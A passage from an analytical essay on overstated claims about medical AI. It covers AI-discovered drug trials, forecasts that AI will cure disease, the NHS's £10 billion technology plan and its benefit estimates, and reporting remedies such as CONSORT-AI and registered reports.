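Insilico Medicine's rentosertib has the best evidence so far of any drug for which AI both identified the target and generated the molecule. It targets a protein called TNIK to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs.

Insilico tested rentosertib in 71 patients at 21 sites in China for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 mL at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 mL on the placebo. *Redefining drug discovery* adds that patients tolerated the drug well and that higher doses worked better, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

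But the 71 patients were divided between several doses and a placebo, so each group was small. The trial was also only slightly larger than the one in which REC-994 looked promising, and much shorter. Lung capacity matters to these patients, but it is a surrogate outcome, and a 12-week trial can't show whether they live longer.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in what it called the world's first Phase III trial of a "generative AI-driven innovative drug". The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks. Generate:Biomedicines had begun a Phase III trial of an AI-engineered antibody for severe asthma nine months earlier. Which trial was first depends on what counts as generative AI and as an innovative drug.

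Two days before that announcement, Insilico Medicine published *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026). The claim rests on six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's age from proteins in their body. A drug could change those proteins without making anyone live longer. It might act on the proteins directly, or the lung disease might have made patients look older on the clocks than they were. Most readers would expect much more from that headline than a change in blood proteins.

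### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill discovered by the American company Nimbus and now owned by Japan's Takeda, is much closer to the market. In June 2026 Takeda reported that zasocitinib had beaten Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, in a Phase III trial. Chu, in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*, describes the difference as statistically significant. Beating a drug that patients can already get is a much more demanding test than beating a placebo. Other Phase III trials also found high rates of clear skin, and the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve it, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

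It is debatable whether AI discovered Takeda's psoriasis drug. Biologists already knew its target, an enzyme called TYK2. Nimbus designed the molecule using machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates how strongly a molecule should stick to its target. Chemists were using such simulations long before the current AI boom. The headline *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown* (Taylor, 2026) identifies the drug by its target and does not mention AI.

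If the FDA approves zasocitinib, someone will probably call it the first AI-discovered drug. The approval would be good evidence that computers can help chemists design a better drug for a known target. It would be much weaker evidence for companies that promise to find new targets with AI, or that use methods that didn't exist in 2016, when work on zasocitinib was under way.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

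To tell whether AI improves drug discovery, we need success rates rather than individual drugs. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group published an analysis of 75 compounds from companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the main figures. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those figures.

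| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Plausible range | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | About 40% |

The Phase I result is probably not luck. If the true success rate were 65%, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed only about one time in 75. The Phase II result is compatible with AI-discovered drugs being far better or far worse than others.

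*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and software can help chemists design for these properties. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if the target is wrong. BEN-2293 and REC-994 fit this pattern, since both were safe but neither worked.

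The high Phase I success rate has less flattering explanations. Repurposed drugs count as AI-discovered in this analysis, and they dominated the AI pipeline before 2020, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*. A drug that people have already taken is unlikely to fail a safety test. AI companies also tend to choose familiar targets. Bender and colleagues, whose objection appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, argue that drugs based on established biology run into fewer safety problems whoever designs them. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that much of the outcome data came from the companies, so failures may be missing for the same reasons that other studies go unpublished.

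Headlines mostly omitted this. Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024) reports the Phase II figure in the text, but a reader who saw only the title would assume that the drugs were more likely to work.

The newer figures from IQVIA, a health data company, are fairer because Roland compares AI programmes with others at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, still substantially more than the others. Phase II rates were about the same in both groups, and too few drugs had reached the end of Phase III to compare. The sample was again small, and the comparison doesn't address the objection about familiar targets.

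A higher Phase I success rate would be valuable even if Phase II rates never improved. At Jayatunga's rates, 35 of every 100 drugs entering trials would get through both phases, compared with 26 if 65% passed Phase I and 40% of those passed Phase II. Roland argues that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more AI-discovered drugs should fail in Phase II, and they don't seem to.

Sceptics can also go beyond the evidence. Khairil and colleagues say that AI may shorten parts of early discovery by 30% to 70%, but that the chance of approval remains within the usual range of about 8% to 12%. Nobody can know that yet, because hardly any of these drugs have been in trials long enough to be approved. By one count, 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials by July 2025, and only eight had completed Phase II. (That is fewer than the ten in the 2024 analysis, presumably because the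 two teams defined AI drugs differently.)

### Forecasts that AI will cure most diseases

As of late 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI has full FDA approval, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Primack and Rychlewski titled their 2026 work *AI is not yet driving drug development*. Some leaders of AI companies still expect enormous progress soon.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, said in a 2025 television interview that AI might help to end disease within about a decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Their companies raise money from investors who hope these predictions are right, though that doesn't make the predictions wrong.

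Hassabis can point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won its developers a Nobel Prize. Finding one protein's shape often used to take years of laboratory work, so it was a huge advance that AlphaFold's database held more than 214 million predictions by 2024. But researchers can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient, and drugs often fail in Phase II because blocking their target doesn't help.

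Amodei's forecast relies on future systems that would do much of the research themselves. The failures of DSP-1181 and BEN-2293 are therefore weak evidence against it, because companies designed those drugs with much older tools. But the length of trials is a problem for the forecast. Better AI might reduce the number of failed trials without shortening a 52-week trial, because even a perfect drug has to be given to patients for long enough to see its effects.

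Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, is optimistic about AI in drug discovery but "highly doubtful" that it will cure most diseases in the next ten years. The number of drugs in trials suggests he is right. Even if curing most diseases required only 1,000 cures, that would take about 10,000 candidates at the current failure rate of nine in ten, or 5,000 if AI doubled the success rate. Trials usually last several years, so most of those candidates would have to be in patients by about 2030 for the successful ones to be approved by 2035.

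Whether the forecasts prove wrong also depends on what counts as a cure by AI. The website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, which stood at zero on 25 November 2026, counts a disease only if AI chose or designed both the target and the molecule, regulators approved the drug, and the drug eliminates or durably reverses the disease. This is too strict for judging Hassabis, who spoke of AI helping. It would exclude a cure that AI designed for a known target, though that distinction would not matter to patients. A fairer test is whether, by 2035, treatments that AI helped to find could cure most people who now have an incurable disease. Amodei's forecast has no fixed deadline, because his 5 to 10 years begin only when sufficiently powerful AI exists.

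Hassabis first said that Isomorphic Labs would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of that year. The company raised $2.1 billion in May, but by late November it had not given a drug to any patient.

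## Why the pattern repeats, and what reduces it

Overstated claims have recurred across several kinds of technology, from MYCIN's rules to today's chatbots, so their causes probably lie at least partly outside the technology. The four common explanations make different predictions.

- *Rewards for researchers and journals.* Favourable results are easier to publish. If this is the main cause, claims should be overstated even where nobody has a product to sell, and less so where journals promise to publish whatever a study finds.
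- *Commercial and political incentives.* Companies need investors and politicians need voters. Claims should then be boldest in announcements, before the evidence arrives.
- *Low evidence requirements for software.* If sellers rarely have to prove a benefit, overstated claims should last longer for software than for drugs.
- *Technical change.* A new method lets people blame earlier failures on the old one. The same mistakes should then recur with each new method, and refuted claims should die sooner in fields where methods change slowly.

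### Testing the explanations

Academic rewards explain the excess of AUCs just above 0.8, since that cut-off is only a convention among researchers. A similar pattern appears in a field with no patients. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) describes a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve fluid-flow equations. In 93% of them, researchers claimed to have beaten traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak comparators. Lee also cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Journals had no chance to reject those results, though researchers may have expected them to.

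Commercial incentives explain Watson better than these rewards do, because IBM could announce its plans without a journal. They also fit DSP-1181, which its developers announced as a breakthrough before they had results from any patient. But they explain the hundreds of covid models poorly, since a team could publish a paper on a model that no hospital ever used.

AI-discovered drugs help test the third explanation, because their developers also need investors but can't sell a drug without trials. Their announcements were at least as bold as those for software. But BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed a trial and never reached pharmacies, whereas Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without an independent test. Strict requirements don't seem to make companies' claims more modest, but they limit how many patients a product reaches before somebody checks those claims.

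Software makers often face much weaker requirements than drug makers. In the US, most AI medical devices need only be substantially equivalent to an existing device. In Britain, the doctor Margaret McCartney complained in *The BMJ* that an AI app serving as the "front door" to NHS care had "no clear regulator, no clear trial process". In *AI medical chatbots*, Salisbury (2026) compares a chatbot's examination score to a drug's effect in a test tube, which would not be enough evidence to sell the drug.

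Technical change explains why developers repeat old mistakes. Most studies of Watson, for instance, lacked the blinded judging that MYCIN's developers had used decades earlier, which suggests that developers had not learned steadily from their predecessors.

It is sometimes right to dismiss an old failure because the technology has since changed. Expert systems failed partly because people had to update the stored knowledge by hand, which is much less of a problem for programs that learn from data. But they also failed because busy doctors had to stop and consult them, and newer technology has not necessarily solved that problem. British doctors in the TRICORDER trial had much the same trouble with an AI stethoscope.

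Refuted claims can also survive when the treatment itself has not changed. Tatsioni (2007) studied how researchers kept defending the claim that vitamin E benefits the heart after large randomised trials had contradicted it.

The cases suggest that academic, commercial and political rewards produce most of the overstated claims. Weak requirements and changing technology mainly affect how long the claims last.

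### The NHS and its £41 billion

In a political example from July 2026, managers of England's National Health Service (NHS) set out how they would spend £10 billion over three years on technology and data. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* put the total benefits at £41 billion over the next decade. It featured two AI tools, one that directs patients to suitable care through the NHS App and one that takes notes during consultations.

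The evidence in the announcement came largely from pilots. After a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients introduced the app's tool, 29% fewer people queued on the phone. In a London emergency department, AI note-taking saved clinicians an average of 47 minutes per shift. The shorter phone queue doesn't show that the tool sent people to the right place.

Trust the Evidence's *Miracles happen* searched for the studies behind these claims. It found no public evaluation of the Sussex pilot that explained how the fall was measured or whether it lasted. The strongest evidence it found was a hospital's own evaluation of note-taking, which was not a large randomised trial.

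*The BMJ* made a broader objection in BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*. It warned that digital systems face far weaker standards than medicines, according to GMJ News' *NHS £10bn AI Investment Lacks Robust Evidence Framework, BMJ Analysis Finds* (2026). New medicines in England need regulatory approval and an assessment by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which considers whether a treatment is worth its cost. Doctors also expect randomised trials before a medicine is widely used.

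In August, NHS England published a breakdown, *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS's technology* (2026), and raised the total to £43 billion by March 2036.

| Programme | Estimated benefit | Confidence in each benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Services for patients, including the NHS App | £15.9bn | 20% to 95% |
| Frontline productivity, including AI note-taking | £15.3bn | 2% to 30% |
| Shared patient and genetic records | £5.7bn | 5% to 70% |
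| Core infrastructure | £4.8bn | 30% to 90% |
| Federated Data Platform | £0.8bn | 20% to 70% |
| Data for running hospitals | £0.7bn | 10% to 90% |
| Cyber security | £0.1bn | 60% |

The confidence figures correct for optimism. If assessors value a benefit at £100 million with 30% confidence, it counts as £30 million. No benefit in the frontline programme has a confidence above 30%, so its £15.3 billion must come from unadjusted benefits of at least £51 billion. A discount that large is prudent, but it also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Between July and August, the total rose by about £2 billion, more than the three smallest programmes combined are expected to contribute.

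NHS England also acknowledges that the evidence is weaker for AI triage and note-taking, the two tools that the July announcement put first.

Most of the frontline benefit is saved staff time. The NHS values it by multiplying the hours saved by the cost of an hour's work, but doesn't currently count any of this as money that can be spent elsewhere. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) reports that studies consistently find AI note-taking reduces the time clinicians spend on documentation. Few of the studies examine what happens to the time saved.

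Suppose a doctor saves two minutes on each of 15 consultations. The estimate can include this as half an hour of the doctor's time. But the clinic can see more patients only if it rearranges its appointments to use those scattered minutes. Otherwise the doctor may have a less exhausting day, which is a benefit but doesn't shorten the waiting list.

Opinion on AI note-taking is divided. BMJ Future Health (2026) quotes a review which concluded that the evidence "does not yet support widespread adoption". *Seizing a rare opportunity* (Mistry, 2026), a report for the health think tank the King's Fund, describes a significant opportunity, provided that the NHS also redesigns services and trains its staff.

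The £41 billion figure was overstated when the NHS announced it, because the announcement gave no range and no warning that the evidence for its main AI tools was weak. The August document disclosed much more. The forecast may still come true, and it has always covered more than AI. *The BMJ* says that much of the gain should come from the triage and note-taking tools. The two programmes that contain these tools account for 72% of the total, but they also include faster connections and online booking, among other things, and the breakdown has no separate figure for AI.

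British governments have made similar promises before. A £12.7 billion national IT programme was meant to give every patient an electronic record by 2010, according to *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*. In 2013 the health secretary set a target for the NHS to go paperless by 2018, but the Fabian Society's *Anatomy of Success* (2026) reports that the NHS was still spending £230 million a year on paper records in 2025. BMJ Future Health reports that only 39 of 184 hospital trusts said they kept fully electronic clinical records. The 2026 plan again includes a single record for every patient.

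The promise has stayed much the same for over twenty years, which fits political incentives better than technical change. A minister gets credit for a plan on the day it is announced, while the benefits here are due by 2036. The government has also committed to making the NHS "the most AI-enabled healthcare system in the world", a goal quoted in the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings*. The NHS could meet that goal by installing a lot of software, even if patients got no healthier.

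The spending may be justified even if the benefit figure isn't. Digital Health's *We need to move from ‘techno optimism’ to ‘techno realism’* judges that the NHS needs about £10 billion to meet its existing commitments. But the government acknowledges in its own analysis, covered in techUK's *Government 10 Year Health Plan impact statement*, that money spent on technology can displace other care. To know whether the plan is good value, we would need to compare it with what else £10 billion could do for patients.

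### Is medical AI worse than the rest of medicine?

Medical claims often proved exaggerated or wrong long before AI was involved. *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (Ioannidis, 2005) followed up 45 studies that had reported an effective treatment and had each been cited more than 1,000 times.

| What later research found | Studies |
|---|---|
| A similar effect | 20 (44%) |
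| A weaker effect | 7 (16%) |
| No benefit, or the opposite result | 7 (16%) |
| Little or nothing, because the claim went largely unchallenged | 11 (24%) |

Of the 34 claims that later research had properly tested, 14 (41%) turned out to be wrong or exaggerated. Studies without randomisation did worst. Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. Among the randomised trials, small ones did worse than large ones.

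Very large effects are especially unreliable. Ioannidis and other colleagues later examined 228,220 trials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012). KQED reports that just under 10% found a very large effect, and that more than 90% of those effects didn't hold up. Most became much smaller rather than disappearing. Medical Xpress' *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (2012) adds that only one treatment in the collection had a large effect on deaths and no major concerns about its evidence. It was a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing.

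*Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* defines a "very large" effect as an odds ratio of at least 5. If 20% of patients recover without a treatment, an odds ratio of 5 means that about 56% recover with it. An effect that large in a small trial is usually due partly to luck, so the next trial will probably find a smaller one. When developers publish an AI model's best score, later scores tend to be lower for the same reason.

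Doctors also adopt treatments that later turn out not to help. *In the Literature* (2013) describes a review of the *New England Journal of Medicine* for 2009, in which 16 of the 35 articles that tested an established practice (46%) contradicted it. That percentage can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and journal editors favor surprising results.

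More than 80% of externally validated radiology algorithms did worse on new data, and more than 90% of very large treatment effects failed to hold up. The slightly lower figure for AI doesn't show that it did better, because the percentages measure different things and the samples were selected differently. The treatment effects were included because they were extreme, while the algorithms were included because somebody had tested them elsewhere.

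AI claims could fail more often simply because fewer of them come from randomised trials. Suppose claims fail at the rates in Ioannidis's sample, 83% without randomisation and 23% with it. About 35% of claims would fail in a field where 20% of the famous studies are non-randomised, and 77% would fail in a field where 90% are, even though each kind of study is equally reliable in both. The 83% comes from only six studies of treatments, so it can't be used to predict how many AI claims will fail.

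A fair comparison would use the same rule to select AI claims and similar medical claims, such as those about the accuracy of blood tests, from the same years. Researchers would then follow both groups for the same length of time, count the claims that nobody had retested, and have judges apply one definition of failure, ideally without knowing which claims involved AI.

*Comparison of Effect Sizes Associated With Biomarkers* (Ioannidis and Panagiotou, 2011) compared highly cited claims about biomarkers (measurable signs of disease or risk, such as a protein in the blood) with later analyses that combined several studies. This could be a model for medical AI, where nobody seems to have made a matched comparison of this kind. The partial comparisons are mixed. AI trials are near the bottom of the range for disclosing results, but reviewers judged a smaller share of them to be at high risk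 of bias than is typical for trials of other treatments.

Nobody has shown whether overstated results are more common in medical AI than in the rest of medicine. Even if they are no more common, a hospital should expect many impressive first results to shrink.

### The case for bold promises

Defenders of bold promises argue that such promises raise money for research that later pays off. Suppose ten projects cost £10 million each, and each has a one-in-ten chance of producing benefits worth £200 million. Together they cost £100 million and produce £200 million on average, so they are worth funding even though about nine will probably fail. But if funders dislike those odds, a developer who states them honestly gets nothing, and a little exaggeration could get useful research funded.

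This argument supports funding risky research better than it supports exaggerating. If all ten teams say they will almost certainly succeed, a funder can't tell the team with a 30% chance from the one with a 1% chance. Disappointment can also lead funders to cut off good projects, as happened after the boom in expert systems. The argument doesn't apply to a hospital that buys a single product, because the hospital doesn't share in the profits of the one project that works.

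Some claims were arguably early rather than wrong. In the MASAI trial, for example, newer mammogram software helped radiologists find more cancers, as the makers of older software had promised theirs would. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled the British screening programme and found that such software would be highly cost-effective. The British EDITH trial will test AI in screening for nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites.

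The early enthusiasts were right that computers could help with mammograms. But their customers were buying the software available at the time, and women screened with it in 2005 could not benefit from a program written fifteen years later. People also tend to remember the early claims that came true and forget the technologies that failed and never recovered.

The strongest argument against waiting for more evidence is that the delay can also harm patients. If a tool would prevent 100 deaths a year and a trial delays it by three years, 300 people would die whom it could have saved. Denniston writes in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* that delay is a potential harm to patients and can ruin the small companies that develop these tools. One health professional, quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, told a government commission that the British approval process "feels too restrictive".

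Whether waiting is worth it depends on how many tools work. Suppose a health service is considering ten tools, and each costs as much as other care that would prevent 30 deaths a year. Each tool that works prevents 100 deaths a year, and the rest do nothing. If five work, adopting all ten prevents 500 deaths a year, 200 more than spending the money on the other care. If only two work, adopting all ten prevents 200 deaths a year, 100 fewer than the other care would. Sceptics and enthusiasts can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about how many of the tools work.

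A health service can often test a new tool without delaying its rollout, by choosing at random which places get it first. The NHS expects its AI triage tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and to be available to every user of its app by April 2028. If it picked the early practices at random, it could compare them with those still waiting, and patients would not, on average, get the tool later than planned. The NHS can do this, since the TRICORDER trial randomised general practices in the same way.

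ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge programme, also rejects the idea that regulation must slow innovation. It argues that much of the innovation people hope for can't happen without institutions they trust to evaluate AI. That seems right for tools that depend on doctors' cooperation, since doctors who expect hype may ignore a good alert.

### Better reporting and truer claims

Most remedies researchers have proposed concern how studies are planned and reported. Better reporting lets readers see what a team did, but it doesn't make the team's conclusion true. A paper can describe every detail of a test on sixty patients at one hospital and still provide little evidence about any other hospital.

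*Trial registration* lets outsiders see what is missing from journal articles, such as the outcomes He and colleagues found only in registries. But it doesn't force anyone to publish, and many AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov have not reported results. Most tests on stored data never enter a registry at all. Registration would probably achieve more if somebody enforced the duty to report results.

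*CONSORT-AI*, published in September 2020, is a checklist for reports of randomised trials of AI. It adds 14 items to an existing list of 37 for trials in general. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials against it and found that the median trial met 90% of the items. Some of the missing items were important ones:

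| Information | Trials that met the item |
|---|---|
| Which version of the AI the trial tested | 20% |
| Where to find the full trial protocol | 31% |
| Whether and how others can get access to the AI or its code | 42% |
| How the team handled poor-quality or missing input data | 63% |
| What errors the AI made, or why nobody analysed them | 77% |

If a trial report doesn't say which version of the AI model the team tested, readers can't tell whether the model was outdated. Without the trial's protocol, it is also harder to check whether the team changed its main outcome.

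CONSORT-AI can't account for much of the 90%, because only ten of the 65 teams said they had used it and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Those ten trials had a median score of 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 that mentioned no guideline, but careful teams may be more likely to use a checklist. Martindale and colleagues found no clear improvement over time, although the trials covered only a short period.

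Trials in journals that required the older, general checklist scored 92%, compared with 82% in journals that required no checklist. Requirements may help, but stricter journals may also attract better papers. The only two trials in journals that required CONSORT-AI both scored 100%, but two trials are too few to prove anything.

A trial can score highly and still provide weak evidence. Sixty per cent of the 65 trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 186 participants. A trial that counts polyps can meet all 51 checklist items without showing that anyone avoided cancer.

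*TRIPOD+AI*, published in 2024, is a similar checklist for studies that build or test prediction models. It updates a 2015 guideline, but reviews of prediction models from 2018 and 2019 still found poor reporting and many unsupported recommendations. Publishing a checklist is therefore not enough, and it is probably too early to tell whether the new version will do better.

Even so, a checklist can make errors easier to find. If a team lists every predictor in its model, a reader can notice that one of them is a code that hospitals assign after the patient has died. Listing the predictors doesn't improve the model, but fewer people will believe the result.

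*Registered reports* change researchers' incentives rather than how they describe their studies. A journal reviews a team's question and methods before the results exist, and promises to publish the study whatever it finds. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers had positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the format may not explain all of it. Teams were not randomly assigned to registered reports, and some may choose the format to test ideas they doubt or repeat other people's work. The 44% figure is also not the "correct" share of positive results. Still, this is the best evidence for any of the four remedies, because it concerns what researchers find rather than how fully they describe it. It also supports the view that academic rewards cause much of the problem.

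Registered reports should suit tests of finished models on future patients, since nobody can have seen those results yet. They are less reliable for studies of stored data, because a team may have tried its model on the data before submitting the plan. They also don't change what a study measures, or stop a press officer from claiming that a sound accuracy result means the model will save lives.

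Requiring more evidence before wide use would deal with that problem more directly. The British government planned to extend NICE's technology appraisals from medicines to some devices and digital products from April 2026, according to Healthcare Digital's *NHS & UK Government Set Radical Course with 10-Year Plan*. Judging by AI-discovered drugs, stricter requirements won't make announcements more modest, but fewer hospitals will buy a product before anyone has tested whether it helps.
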